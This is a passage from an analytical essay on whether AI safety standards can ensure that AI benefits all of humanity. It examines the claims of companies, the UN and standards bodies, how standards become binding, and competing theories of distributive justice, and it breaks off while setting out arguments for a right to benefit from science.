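# Whether AI safety standards can ensure that all of humanity shares in the benefits of AI

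## The claim and what an AI safety standard is

An AI safety standard is an agreed, written requirement or test meant to keep an AI system's risks within stated limits. Some standards are voluntary, and others bind developers through law or contract. Standards bodies, the organisations that draft and adopt standards, already cover fields from food safety to healthcare. Governments, United Nations agencies and AI companies now want similar standards for AI, especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of them also promise that shared safety standards will help AI benefit everyone on Earth, but they seldom explain how a technical document would do this.

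### Who makes the claim, and in what words

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has the best-known version of the claim. Its Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for global standards on frontier AI, repeats the mission in its first line. The web summary of OpenAI's public policy agenda comes closest to the full claim. It lists "global standards to ensure AI benefits society" (OpenAI, 2026), although "to ensure" could describe either the standards or the whole agenda.

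An earlier wording of OpenAI's mission included safety. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that OpenAI's US tax forms for 2022 gave its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A form it filed in late 2025 gives the present mission, which omits "safely". Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, reported concern that OpenAI, now with profit-sharing investors on its board, would give safety less weight. The Charter allows a milder reading, because alongside the mission it lists "broadly distributed benefits" and "long-term safety" as separate principles with different commitments. On either reading, the Charter treats safe AI and widely shared AI as different things.

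UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the claim in a speech in Geneva on 6 July 2026, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He argued that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share their methods for testing AI and gauging its risks, and agree on who is responsible for what, while incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and closed with a call for AI "by humanity, with humanity and for all humanity".

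The standards bodies have their own text, the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025. Its signatories are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the UN agency for digital technologies. As ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) records, the three made four commitments in order to "allow all people and society to benefit from the AI revolution":

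- to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning the ways in which people, organisations and the environment interact with a system;
- to deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights bear on each other;
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies the standards;
- to enhance public-private collaboration on building AI skills and capacity.

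Only the last of these comes close to giving anyone access to AI. The other three concern how the bodies write standards and with whom, and none of the four mentions prices, incomes or computing power.

### What a standard contains

In engineering, the word "standard" has a narrow sense. IEEE SA (2021), the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, reserves the title "standard" for documents with mandatory requirements, while a "recommended practice" gives recommendations and a "guide" gives information. Mandatory sentences use the verb "shall", which IEEE PSRC's *“Standards” Word Usage* explains as a requirement from which a user may not deviate and still conform. "Mandatory" here means required of anyone who wants to claim conformity. A firm can ignore a voluntary standard altogether, but it cannot skip a "shall" clause and still claim to meet the standard.

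AI safety standards come in four kinds: definitions, measurement methods, management processes and performance thresholds. Real documents often mix them. Suppose a standards body wants to limit dangerous medical advice from chatbots. The definition specifies which errors count as severe. The measurement method specifies 10,000 test questions and who grades the answers. The management process requires a named employee to review every severe error within a week. The performance threshold allows at most five severe errors in the 10,000 answers. If "severe" covers only advice that would put a patient in hospital, graders find four severe errors and the chatbot passes. If the definition is widened to include advice that would delay needed care, they find forty in the same answers and the chatbot fails. A dispute over the wording of a definition can therefore matter as much as a dispute over the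 limit.

One proposed standard that defines terms would set common severity levels for AI incidents. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's suggestion that countries use such levels to classify, track and report incidents. Without them, regulators in Nairobi and Tokyo could both record "serious" incidents and mean different things.

Measurement methods set out what a tester should do and disclose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report on a frontier model increasingly needs to contain: the system tested, the tools it could use, the software around it, the techniques testers used to draw out its abilities, the resources available to them, and the checks they ran on the results. Two laboratories that differ on any of these can get different scores from the same model. A measurement standard makes results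 comparable but does not limit what a model may do.

The leading example of a management process is ISO 42001, which covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI work, how staff assess risks, and how they review and correct what they do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach to frontier risk. Conformity describes the organisation, and a well-run organisation can still release a model that fails in a way its reviewers did not foresee.

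Most people picture performance thresholds when they hear "safety standard", but for frontier AI these are the least settled kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a series of shared capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass. Firms have their own thresholds, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for when a model reaches one and which safeguards are then sufficient. But a company writes such rules for itself and can change them, so they lack the agreement that a standard requires.

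### How a voluntary text becomes binding

International standards begin as voluntary texts. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), an account of the Seoul summit, describes ISO's standards as "voluntary and market-relevant". In September, OpenAI proposed voluntary standards for frontier AI. The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and build on a network of AI safety institutes in countries that include Japan, Kenya, India and the UK. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop ways to measure their risks. Constantin reports that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to put them into its law. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will build a voluntary effort with other frontier laboratories "with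 or without government support".

Before an AI safety standard constrains anyone, someone must turn its clauses into checks that an outsider can carry out, and someone with power over the developer must attach a consequence to the result. These checks are called conformity assessment, which covers any activity that determines whether a product, system or service meets a standard's requirements, usually by testing or inspection. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, to translate international standards for AI into assessment criteria that third parties can apply. Legislators, buyers, insurers and trading partners can all impose consequences based on the results.

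Law is the most direct route. A parliament or regulator creates a duty and either copies the standard, refers to it, or accepts conformity as evidence that a firm has met the duty. Partial versions already exist for frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, and it drew on ISO 42001 to do so. A voluntary management standard thus shapes how a company meets a legal duty, even where no statute requires the company to follow it.

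Laws that require the same test with the same pass mark can differ in strictness, depending on what happens when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two company proposals from 2026. Under OpenAI's, the test would provide information, but the government evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic's proposal, modeled on the US aviation regulator, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

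Buyers can enforce a standard through procurement contracts. A health ministry that wants an AI system to read X-rays can require bidders to hold a certificate of conformity with a named standard. No law compels developers to get the certificate, but they cannot win the contract without it, and a winner who later falls short of the standard is in breach. If enough large buyers use the same clause, developers need the certificate to enter the market. Insurers can apply similar pressure by refusing to cover a hospital's AI-related claims, or charging more, unless the hospital uses conforming systems. The hospital then passes the requirement on to its supplier. Both routes reach only developers who need the buyer's money or the insurer's cover, so they may not reach a group that releases a free model for anyone to download.

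Trade law also encourages governments to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes a standard from a "technical regulation", a rule on product characteristics "with which compliance is mandatory". Article 2.4 requires member governments that need a technical regulation to base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. Under Article 2.5, other members must presume, until someone shows otherwise, that a regulation in line with an international standard creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that prefers its own rule may have to defend it in a dispute. A voluntary standard can therefore become the default content of national laws, even in countries that had little part in drafting it. It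 is less clear how far this applies to AI, because the treaty's language fits a medical device with AI inside more easily than a model that a company runs on its own servers and offers abroad as a service.

### Benefit, voice and risk

The claim that standards will make AI benefit all of humanity combines three different questions: who should benefit from AI, who should have a say in how people build and govern it, and how society should control its risks.

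In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They distinguish it from a right to say how the technology is governed and from the case for measures against its risks, though they think both of those are probably sound. They count a good, service or income as a material benefit only if a person actually receives it, so a chance to obtain one is not enough. Some company language promises less than this. For example, OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), says that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates.

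Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with a case that shows how wide the gap between safety and benefit can be. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in births that otherwise often ended in death. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect its business, and other doctors got a similar device only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, published his own design in 1723. A safety standard for forceps would not have helped women whose doctors had no access to them. By contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt without royalties in 1959. The belt spread because it worked and because Volvo shared the patent, but a safety test can establish only that it worked.

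Voice can be separate from both. A farmer may get free, accurate weather forecasts from an AI system without having any influence over its design. A country may have a vote in a standards body while most of its people lack internet access. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects people who will never use the model and whom nobody consulted.

In the Geneva speech, Guterres proposed a different remedy for each of the three questions. He called for common baselines and testing methods to address risk. On voice, he pointed to the Global Dialogue, where every country has a seat, after years in which most nations "had no say" in decisions that will shape their futures. Eleven days later in Shanghai, Guterres (2026) made the point about voice in the title of *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, saying that such technology "must be shaped by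 all humanity". To spread the benefits, he proposed in Geneva a capacity-building network and a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund would be largely unnecessary if common safety rules were enough to spread the gains. Guterres called present public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" beside private investment of nearly half a trillion dollars in a year.

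Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, makes a similar distinction. In interviews published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) before the Geneva meeting, he said that the world lacks the right tools for governing AI and, as a further problem, lacks good ways to steer the benefits so that everyone shares them.

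### What "ensure" can mean

The verb in the claim is slippery. It can mean to guarantee a result, to make it more likely, or to supply something without which it cannot happen. Let *B* stand for the outcome in which everyone benefits from AI, and *S* for developers meeting the safety standards. The three senses are then:

- guarantee: P(*B* given *S*) = 1;
- make more likely: P(*B* given *S*) > P(*B* given not-*S*);
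- necessary condition: P(*B* given not-*S*) = 0.

Whether the claim is true depends on whether it means that standards make shared benefits more likely, guarantee them or are necessary for them. If, hypothetically, the chance that everyone benefits were 10 per cent without standards and 15 per cent with them, standards would make the outcome more likely without guaranteeing it or being necessary for it. If the chance without standards were zero instead, standards would be necessary, but there would still be an 85 per cent chance that not everyone benefits. The comparison also has to be between worlds that are otherwise alike. Rich countries may both adopt more standards and spread benefits more widely, so the two could go together even if neither caused the other.

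Standards writers avoid the strongest sense of "ensure". IEEE SA's manual for drafters lists "ensure" and "guarantee" among the words to change wherever they are inaccurate, especially on matters of safety, and suggests "to improve safety" in place of "to ensure safety". It also bars "safe" unless testing has shown a practice to be safe in all cases, and adds that this is typically not so. It allows "safer" if that can be demonstrated. A drafter who followed this advice could not write that a standard ensures that AI is safe, let alone that it ensures that all of humanity shares in the benefits of AI.

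Sung Hwan Cho, the president of ISO, used the third sense in Seoul. ISO quotes him as saying that "to ensure this potential is realized equitably and responsibly, International Standards are essential". Taken strictly, this is hard to reconcile with Guterres's examples of a rural clinic where AI reads a mother's scan in time to catch a cancer, and a smallholder who plants with good forecasts. Guterres says both are "happening today", before the common baselines he calls for in the same speech are in place, so some people already benefit without them. Cho could reply that reaching everyone is harder than reaching some people, or that the gains will not last if a frontier system causes a disaster. Both replies are reasonable, but they need their own arguments.

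The middle sense has the best-developed mechanism. Guterres said at a summit in India in February 2026 that shared tests would let a startup in New Delhi sell worldwide with confidence, because buyers elsewhere would recognise the benchmarks, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a related effect: developers may hold back from exporting to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, and common standards could remove that obstacle. Yet when they match the tasks of international institutions to their goals, they mark setting safety standards "yes" for harmonising regulation and for safe development, but "no" for spreading beneficial technology. They assign that last goal to other tasks, chiefly distributing AI and enabling access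 to it. The two positions are compatible, because standards can make trade in AI easier without being a way to deliver it to people who cannot pay.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* likens standards for frontier laboratories to building and fire codes, "which have saved countless lives". Fire codes have saved lives by making it less likely that a house burns down with people inside, but nobody expects them to provide homes for people who have none. The comparison also suggests that AI safety standards can reduce harm without ensuring that everyone shares in the benefits.

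### The argument in numbered steps

No organisation sets out the whole argument from safety standards to shared benefits. The reconstruction below gives fair weight to each part of the claim.

1. Everyone is entitled to benefit from AI.
2. Safe AI brings benefits that reach everyone.
3. Systems that meet the standards are safe for everyone.
4. The standards are by everyone and for everyone.
5. The rules do not take access away from those who need it.

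Conclusion: safety standards can ensure that all of humanity shares in the benefits of AI.

The argument rests mainly on premises 2 and 3. If meeting the standards makes a system safe for everyone, and safe systems bring benefits to everyone, then systems that meet the standards bring benefits to everyone. Premise 1 is a moral statement that explains why leaving some people out would count as a failure, but it does not strengthen this inference. Premise 4 supports premise 3, because the people who write a standard decide which harms to test for and may overlook those that fall on people unlike themselves. It also addresses who should have a say. Premise 5 rules out one way the argument could fail, in which a rule makes a system safer but also keeps some people from using it, for instance by limiting a model to selected users.

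The argument also depends on developers meeting the standards, a premise its supporters usually leave unstated. This is far from certain when the standards are voluntary. Altman and Pachocki themselves write that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", and a laboratory that takes on the burden of a standard alone may fall behind rivals that do not. The argument therefore relies on pressure from legislators, buyers, insurers and trade partners.

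How strong the premises must be depends on what "ensure" means. If it means "guarantee", a single group of people whom safe AI does not reach is enough to defeat premise 2 and the conclusion. If it means "make more likely", the premises can have exceptions, provided that standards improve everyone's prospects. The claim that standards are essential does not follow from the five premises, because even if standards lead to shared benefits, people might share in those benefits without them. Defending that claim would require showing that uncontrolled AI would destroy the gains for everybody and that only standards could prevent this. Bengio has at least raised concern about the first point, saying in interviews carried by Global Issues that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The second point is harder to show, since national laws,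 liability suits and a company's own caution can also reduce risk where no international standard exists.

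## What it means for AI to benefit all of humanity

AI could raise the world's total income and still leave a billion people poorer. Whether that would count as benefiting humanity depends on what the phrase means, which company missions do not define. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone", which is no more specific than OpenAI's. Either mission could mean that the total gain is as large as possible, that nobody loses, that each person gains, that everyone reaches a minimum, that the worst off get priority, or that the gap between people narrows. Philosophers and economists have defined all of these, and the definitions conflict even in very simple cases.

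### Four groups and three policies

A hypothetical world has four equally large groups, whose members have incomes of 200, 100, 40 and 10. When advanced AI arrives, governments can choose among three policies for developing and taxing it. The table shows incomes under each policy, with the change in brackets.

| | Start | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest group | 200 | 450 (+250) | 400 (+200) | 230 (+30) |
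| Second group | 100 | 120 (+20) | 120 (+20) | 120 (+20) |
| Third group | 40 | 40 (0) | 44 (+4) | 55 (+15) |
| Poorest group | 10 | 5 (−5) | 11 (+1) | 20 (+10) |
| Total | 350 | 615 (+265) | 575 (+225) | 425 (+75) |
| Richest divided by poorest | 20 | 90 | 36.4 | 11.5 |
| Richest minus poorest | 190 | 445 | 389 | 210 |

Let *x*ᵢ be the income of group *i* before the policy, *y*ᵢ its income afterwards, and *d*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ the change.

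**Greatest total gain** means choosing the policy with the largest sum of all the *d*ᵢ. Policy A has the largest sum, 265, although the poorest group loses half its income. There is still a serious argument for A, because the government could redistribute some of the gains. If it took 30 from the richest group and gave 15 to each of the two poorest, incomes would be 420, 120, 55 and 20. Three groups would then have the same incomes as under C, and the richest would have 190 more. The case for A therefore depends heavily on whether the government would make the transfer and how much the taxes would reduce total income.

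It also matters whether one adds up income or well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains, advocates of welfare-based principles, including utilitarians, do not treat material goods as the primary concern. An extra 10 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If well-being rose by the same amount each time a person's income doubled, total well-being would be highest under C, where the poorest group's income doubles, and lowest under A, where it halves. A utilitarian could therefore reject the policy with the largest total income.

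**A Pareto improvement** is a change in which no one loses and someone gains, so every *d*ᵢ is at least zero and at least one is above zero. A fails this test, while B and C pass. The test doesn't rank B against C, because the richest group would lose 170 in a move from B to C and the two poorest groups would lose in a move back. Rawls (1999) makes this point in *A Theory of Justice* about the related idea of Pareto efficiency. An arrangement is efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Even an arrangement in which one person has everything can be efficient, and so can serfdom, if reform would hurt the landowners. Among the three policies here, A is efficient too, since the richest group would lose from a switch to B or C.

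**Every person gains** is a stricter test that requires every *d*ᵢ to be above zero. A policy with changes of 200, 20, 0 and 0 would be a Pareto improvement but would fail this test, because half the world would get nothing. Of the six readings, this is the closest to the ordinary sense of "benefits everyone". Both B and C pass, although under B the poorest group receives less than 0.5 per cent of the total gain.

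The test also needs a baseline. The table compares incomes with those at the start, but the poorest group's income might have risen to 12 without AI. In that case, Policy B would have made the group worse off by leaving its income at 11. So a company that reports rising incomes among its poorest users has not shown that AI helped them.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, adopt a version of this reading for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities. Their "universal benefit" requires that everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence, or whom it could harm, gets some share of the benefit. The share is compensation for risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear some of the danger from it. They also say that her share should be commensurate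 with her risk, so a token amount would not be enough. If she faced a 1 per cent chance of a loss worth 1,000 to her, she would need a gain of about 10.1 in the other 99 per cent of cases to break even.

### A minimum, priority and the gap

**Sufficiency** requires everyone to reach a minimum *s*, so that *y*ᵢ ≥ *s* for every group. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known defence in 1987, arguing that morality requires that everyone have enough, not that everyone have the same. Most egalitarians agree that everyone should have enough, but dispute his further claim that, once everyone does, it no longer matters morally whether some have more than others. With a minimum of 15, only C passes, and on Frankfurt's view it would not matter morally whether the richest group had 230 or 23,000.

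Which policies pass depends largely on the minimum chosen. B and C both meet a minimum of 11, but none of the three policies meets a minimum of 25. The starting incomes already meet a minimum of 10, so AI need not add anything to satisfy it. This is even odder because "benefit" suggests a change for the better, while sufficiency concerns how much people have. A defender of the sufficiency reading has to say how high the minimum is and whether AI must contribute to it.

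Bostrom and colleagues describe how AI might make the economy so large that 5 per cent of its output could pay every human being a minimum income of $40,000 a year. At the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, that income would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates. World output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings, before 5 per cent was enough. They argue that what matters most in such a world is that the powerful are at least slightly generous. A poor state that gives away 0.1 per cent of its income makes little difference to anyone, but 0.1 per cent of an extremely rich state's income could end poverty everywhere. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

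**Priority to the worst off** needs no minimum. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) defines the Priority View as the claim that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Utilitarians favor helping the poor because money does more for them, but on the Priority View even an equal benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. A person's priority depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

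On this view, we should maximise the sum of *f*(*y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ now stands for well-being and *f* rises more and more slowly as *y*ᵢ grows. The shape of *f* determines how much priority the badly off get. If *f* is the square root, B ranks first with 40.9, against 40.7 for A and 38.0 for C. If *f* is the natural logarithm, which gives the badly off more priority, C ranks first with 17.2, against 17.0 for B and 16.2 for A. Parfit concedes that the view does not specify how much priority to give and that we must use our judgement.

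Rawls's "difference principle" gives the worst off absolute priority. It permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which amounts to choosing the policy with the highest minimum *y*ᵢ. That policy is C, with a minimum of 20 against 11 and 5 for the others. Rawls would allow entrepreneurs to earn more than labourers if the incentive raised what labourers could expect. But he calls an arrangement unjust if smaller gains at the top would improve the position of the worst off. By that standard B is unjust if C is available, even though everyone gains under B, because the better off have no veto over benefits to the least favoured. Rawls wrote the principle for the basic institutions of a society, so using it to judge a single policy for the whole world extends it well beyond its original purpose.

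**A narrower gap** usually means a lower ratio of top to bottom incomes. Only C lowers this ratio, from 20 to 11.5, while A raises it to 90 and B to 36.4. But even under C, the difference in income between richest and poorest grows from 190 to 210. Anyone who promises that AI will reduce inequality therefore has to specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference.

Parfit raises a more basic problem, the Levelling Down Objection. If a disaster cut everyone's income to 10, the ratio would fall to 1 and nobody would be better off. People who think inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster was in one way an improvement, and many find this absurd. They can reply that equality is only one of their values and that the losses outweigh the gain in equality. This position is coherent, but it means a narrower gap is not enough by itself to show that AI has benefited anybody.

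### An opportunity to benefit

All six readings assume that people actually receive the gains in the table. OpenAI's plan for broad benefit instead promises everyone "an opportunity" for a share, which many people could have without benefiting. For example, a free AI model that gives farming advice might be open to all 1,000 adults in a village. Perhaps 600 have a phone and a signal, 350 of those speak a language that the model handles well, and 200 of those farm land where the advice raises the harvest. The developer could say that it gave 1,000 people an opportunity even though only 200 benefited.

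Rawls distinguishes formal from fair equality of opportunity. Formal equality gives everyone the same legal right of access, which all 1,000 villagers have. Fair equality requires that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects, whatever their social starting point. That would require removing the phone and language barriers. Even then, villagers without land might get nothing from the model.

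Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a stricter standard, since they count only what a person receives, but they allow the benefit to be indirect. A farmer without a phone counts if a cooperative passes on the advice, and so does a landless labourer who receives a payment from the profits of AI. They accept that some people may be owed more than others, for instance because they contributed more, but hold that everyone is owed something significant in almost all cases where the facts resemble today's. Policy B's extra 1 for the poorest group might not be significant.

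Opportunity still matters in its own right. Rawls argues that even if closing some positions to certain groups made everybody richer, including those shut out, the excluded could justly complain that they had lost the chance to develop and exercise their abilities. By the same reasoning, a country could still object if its people received generous payments from foreign AI firms but could never build or shape the technology.

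### Good prospects and good outcomes

People may also disagree about whether everyone has benefited because they judge at different times. Before a policy takes effect, they can ask whether each person's expected gain is positive (E[*d*ᵢ] > 0 for everybody). Afterwards, they can ask whether each person did in fact gain. Suppose an AI diagnostic tool improves the health of 99 patients in 100 by 10 units and lowers that of the remaining one by 100. Each patient's expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 units, but if a million people use the tool, about 10,000 will be worse off.

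That calculation assumes the errors affect patients independently. If they all come from one hidden flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that all million patients gain and a 1 per cent chance that all of them lose. The expected gain per person is still 8.9. The average error rate is the same in both cases, although most people would regard the second as a different kind of danger.

A change can also raise poor people's expected income without reducing the number of people who are poor. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an upheaval that randomly reassigns everyone's economic position. In the four-group world, everyone's expected income would be 87.5. Members of the poorest group would expect to gain 77.5, but a quarter of the population would still have 10 afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues remark that people who favour redistribution to the poor on unselfish grounds typically want less inequality,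 and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects or by how they actually end up. Contractualists judge a principle by whether each individual affected could reasonably reject it, so they need to decide what an individual may complain about. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* considers the view that the strength of a person's claim depends on the policy's expected value for that person. The paper rejects this view because it has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and concludes that they should look at outcomes. But outcomes are a demanding test in a population of billions, where almost any useful activity, including vaccination, will seriously harm someone. Uncertainty also complicates giving priority to the worse off, because the extra weight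 could go to people with poor prospects or to people who end up badly off. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defines the view in terms of risk and defends its central principle, but argues that the view as a whole fails.

For a risk as large as human extinction, measuring outcomes comes too late to help the victims. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose compensating people for the chance of harm, especially when the harm would kill them and they couldn't be compensated afterwards. If things went well, the girl in Azerbaijan would get her share in return for the danger she had already faced. Her benefit is therefore measured by her expected gain before the transition and by her actual share after it.

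### Countries, and people not yet born

When governments speak of benefits for all, they often mean all countries. If the richest and poorest groups in the example live in one country and the two middle groups in another, Policy A raises the first country's total income from 210 to 455 and the second's from 140 to 160. Both countries gain, even though the poorest quarter of humanity loses half its income. Group averages can also hide losses. Under Policy B, the poorest group gains 1 on average, but half its members could gain 3 while the other half lose 1.

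Dennis and colleagues separate two worries that national averages don't distinguish. One is that the gains from AI will go to high-income countries rather than low- and middle-income ones. The other is that they will go to owners of capital rather than workers, which could happen in any country. They also treat national self-determination in AI as a distinct goal. A government that spends ten times the market price to train its own model may gain independence from foreign suppliers but leave its citizens poorer. On Parfit's Priority View, borders make no difference to how much a benefit matters. But many of the views he groups as contractarian, which base fairness on cooperation within a community, exclude outsiders however badly off they are.

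"All of humanity" may also include future people. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two aims: that Earth-originating life eventually reaches its full potential, and that progress comes soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. These aims can conflict. For example, the gains might begin in five years on one path, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and in thirty years on another, with a 2 per cent chance. A 70-year-old who cared only about their own prospects might choose the fast path, while someone who cared mainly about future generations would choose the slow one. Bostrom and colleagues leave decision-makers to weigh the two aims according to their own values.

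Rawls also provides for later generations. The final version of the difference principle, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2015), requires the greatest benefit for the least advantaged "consistent with the just savings principle", a duty to set aside enough for those who come after. "Every person gains" is much harder to apply to later generations. Parfit's comparisons involve the same people in each outcome, but a technology that changes how people live and work will also change who meets whom and which children are born. Someone born in 2090 under Policy C might never have existed under Policy A, and so has no income under Policy A to compare.

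### What a standard could check

A standard can test only what an assessor can observe about a system or its developer, so it is best suited to setting minimum levels. A clause could require a medical chatbot to answer at least 95 per cent of test questions correctly in each of fifty named languages, or to run on a phone that costs less than $50. A clause could also adapt Rawls's difference principle and judge a system by its score for the group it serves worst. Rawls notes that the principle requires identifying the least favoured people and what they would prefer, but not comparing everyone's benefits exactly. Similarly, an assessor would need to find only the lowest score, though the group with that score might not be the poorest people in the world.

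A standard could apply the Pareto test by requiring that a new version of a model make no more errors for any listed group than the old version did. This rule would miss individuals within a listed group who are made worse off, and anyone outside the listed groups. A limit on the gap between groups is just as easy to check, but it again faces the Levelling Down Objection. If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Swahili, the developer could meet the limit by making the English version worse. The limit would therefore have to come with a minimum score.

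Testing a system against these clauses cannot show whether the world is under Policy A, B or C. The same model could produce the same test results under all three, because the differences in income come from prices, taxes and ownership. Statisticians can measure incomes afterwards, but even a perfect record of who gained would not show whether a particular system conformed. An auditor could verify that a company had paid out a promised share of its profits, but this check on benefit sharing would need its own clause, separate from any safety test.

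Opportunity is easier to check than material benefit. An assessor can confirm without fieldwork that an AI service is available in 150 countries at a stated price. To find out whether the service raised harvests in a village, the assessor has to conduct surveys after its release and compare the results with those from similar villages that didn't use it.

Pre-release tests also assess prospects rather than outcomes. The medical chatbot in the earlier example was allowed at most five severe errors per 10,000 answers. At that rate, it could make 500 severe errors in a million answers and still conform to the standard. If real questions resemble the test questions, the limit indicates how likely a typical user is to get a bad answer. Regulators need incident reports from actual use to learn who was harmed. For people not yet born, such reports will come too late, so the most a standard can do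 for them is limit the chance of a disaster they would inherit.

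## Whether everyone is entitled to benefit

The argument that safety standards can ensure shared benefits starts from the premise that everyone is entitled to benefit from AI. If they are, a company or government that leaves people out wrongs them. Without that entitlement, sharing the gains would be generous but optional, and a company that promised to benefit all of humanity would be bound only by its promise.

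Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the premise with five arguments. Their Central Claim covers "advanced" technologies, meaning those that can transform many aspects of life and create enormous value, so it might not apply to AI if AI fell short of this. Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, though they say the paper does not necessarily reflect the company's views. Their conclusion would place duties on their employer, but it would also let the company earn more from AI than others do and meet some of those duties through ordinary sales, so their affiliation does not obviously bias the paper in one direction.

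### The right to science in law

Human rights law already includes the idea that everyone should share in the benefits of science. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". It also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific, literary or artistic work. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the science clause because they thought economic development required access to science. René Cassin, a French jurist who co-wrote the draft, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

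Unlike the Declaration, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is a treaty, which came into force in 1976 and binds the states that ratify it. Its Article 15 recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and it protects authors' interests in almost the same words as the Declaration. The duties fall on states, not companies. Article 2 requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards realising the rights progressively, so a poor state does not breach the treaty merely because it cannot yet provide everything. The United States, home to OpenAI and Google, signed in 1977 but did not ratify, as Encyclopedia.com's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* records, so Article 15 does not bind the government with the most direct power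 over those companies.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) is the most detailed official interpretation of Article 15. It is authoritative but does not bind states. The Committee counts material products such as vaccines and fertilisers, scientific knowledge, and the critical thinking that science teaches as benefits. It holds that people have a right to take part in science as well as to receive its products, partly because the French, Spanish and Russian texts of Article 27 use words meaning "participate" where the English uses "share". On this reading, generous payments from AI firms would not by themselves satisfy Article 15.

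The Committee gives priority to some duties, including the duty to ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other economic and social rights. A state that fails must show that it made every reasonable effort. So a government would need a much stronger justification for blocking a cheap, reliable AI tool for detecting tuberculosis than for failing to give every citizen a frontier chatbot. The Committee also holds that states must regulate the multinational companies they control, even when those companies act abroad, and that people can enforce the right in court.

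### Basic needs

A treaty shows what governments have agreed to, but people could have a moral claim even against a government that never signed. The first of the five arguments derives such a claim from human rights:

1. Everyone has a right to the goods that a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, education and shelter.
2. Many people lack these goods.
3. An advanced technology is necessary for providing them, or is the best feasible way to do so.
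4. When those with the first responsibility fail to provide them, the duty passes to whoever is able to help.

Conclusion: people who lack these goods have a claim to benefit from the technology.

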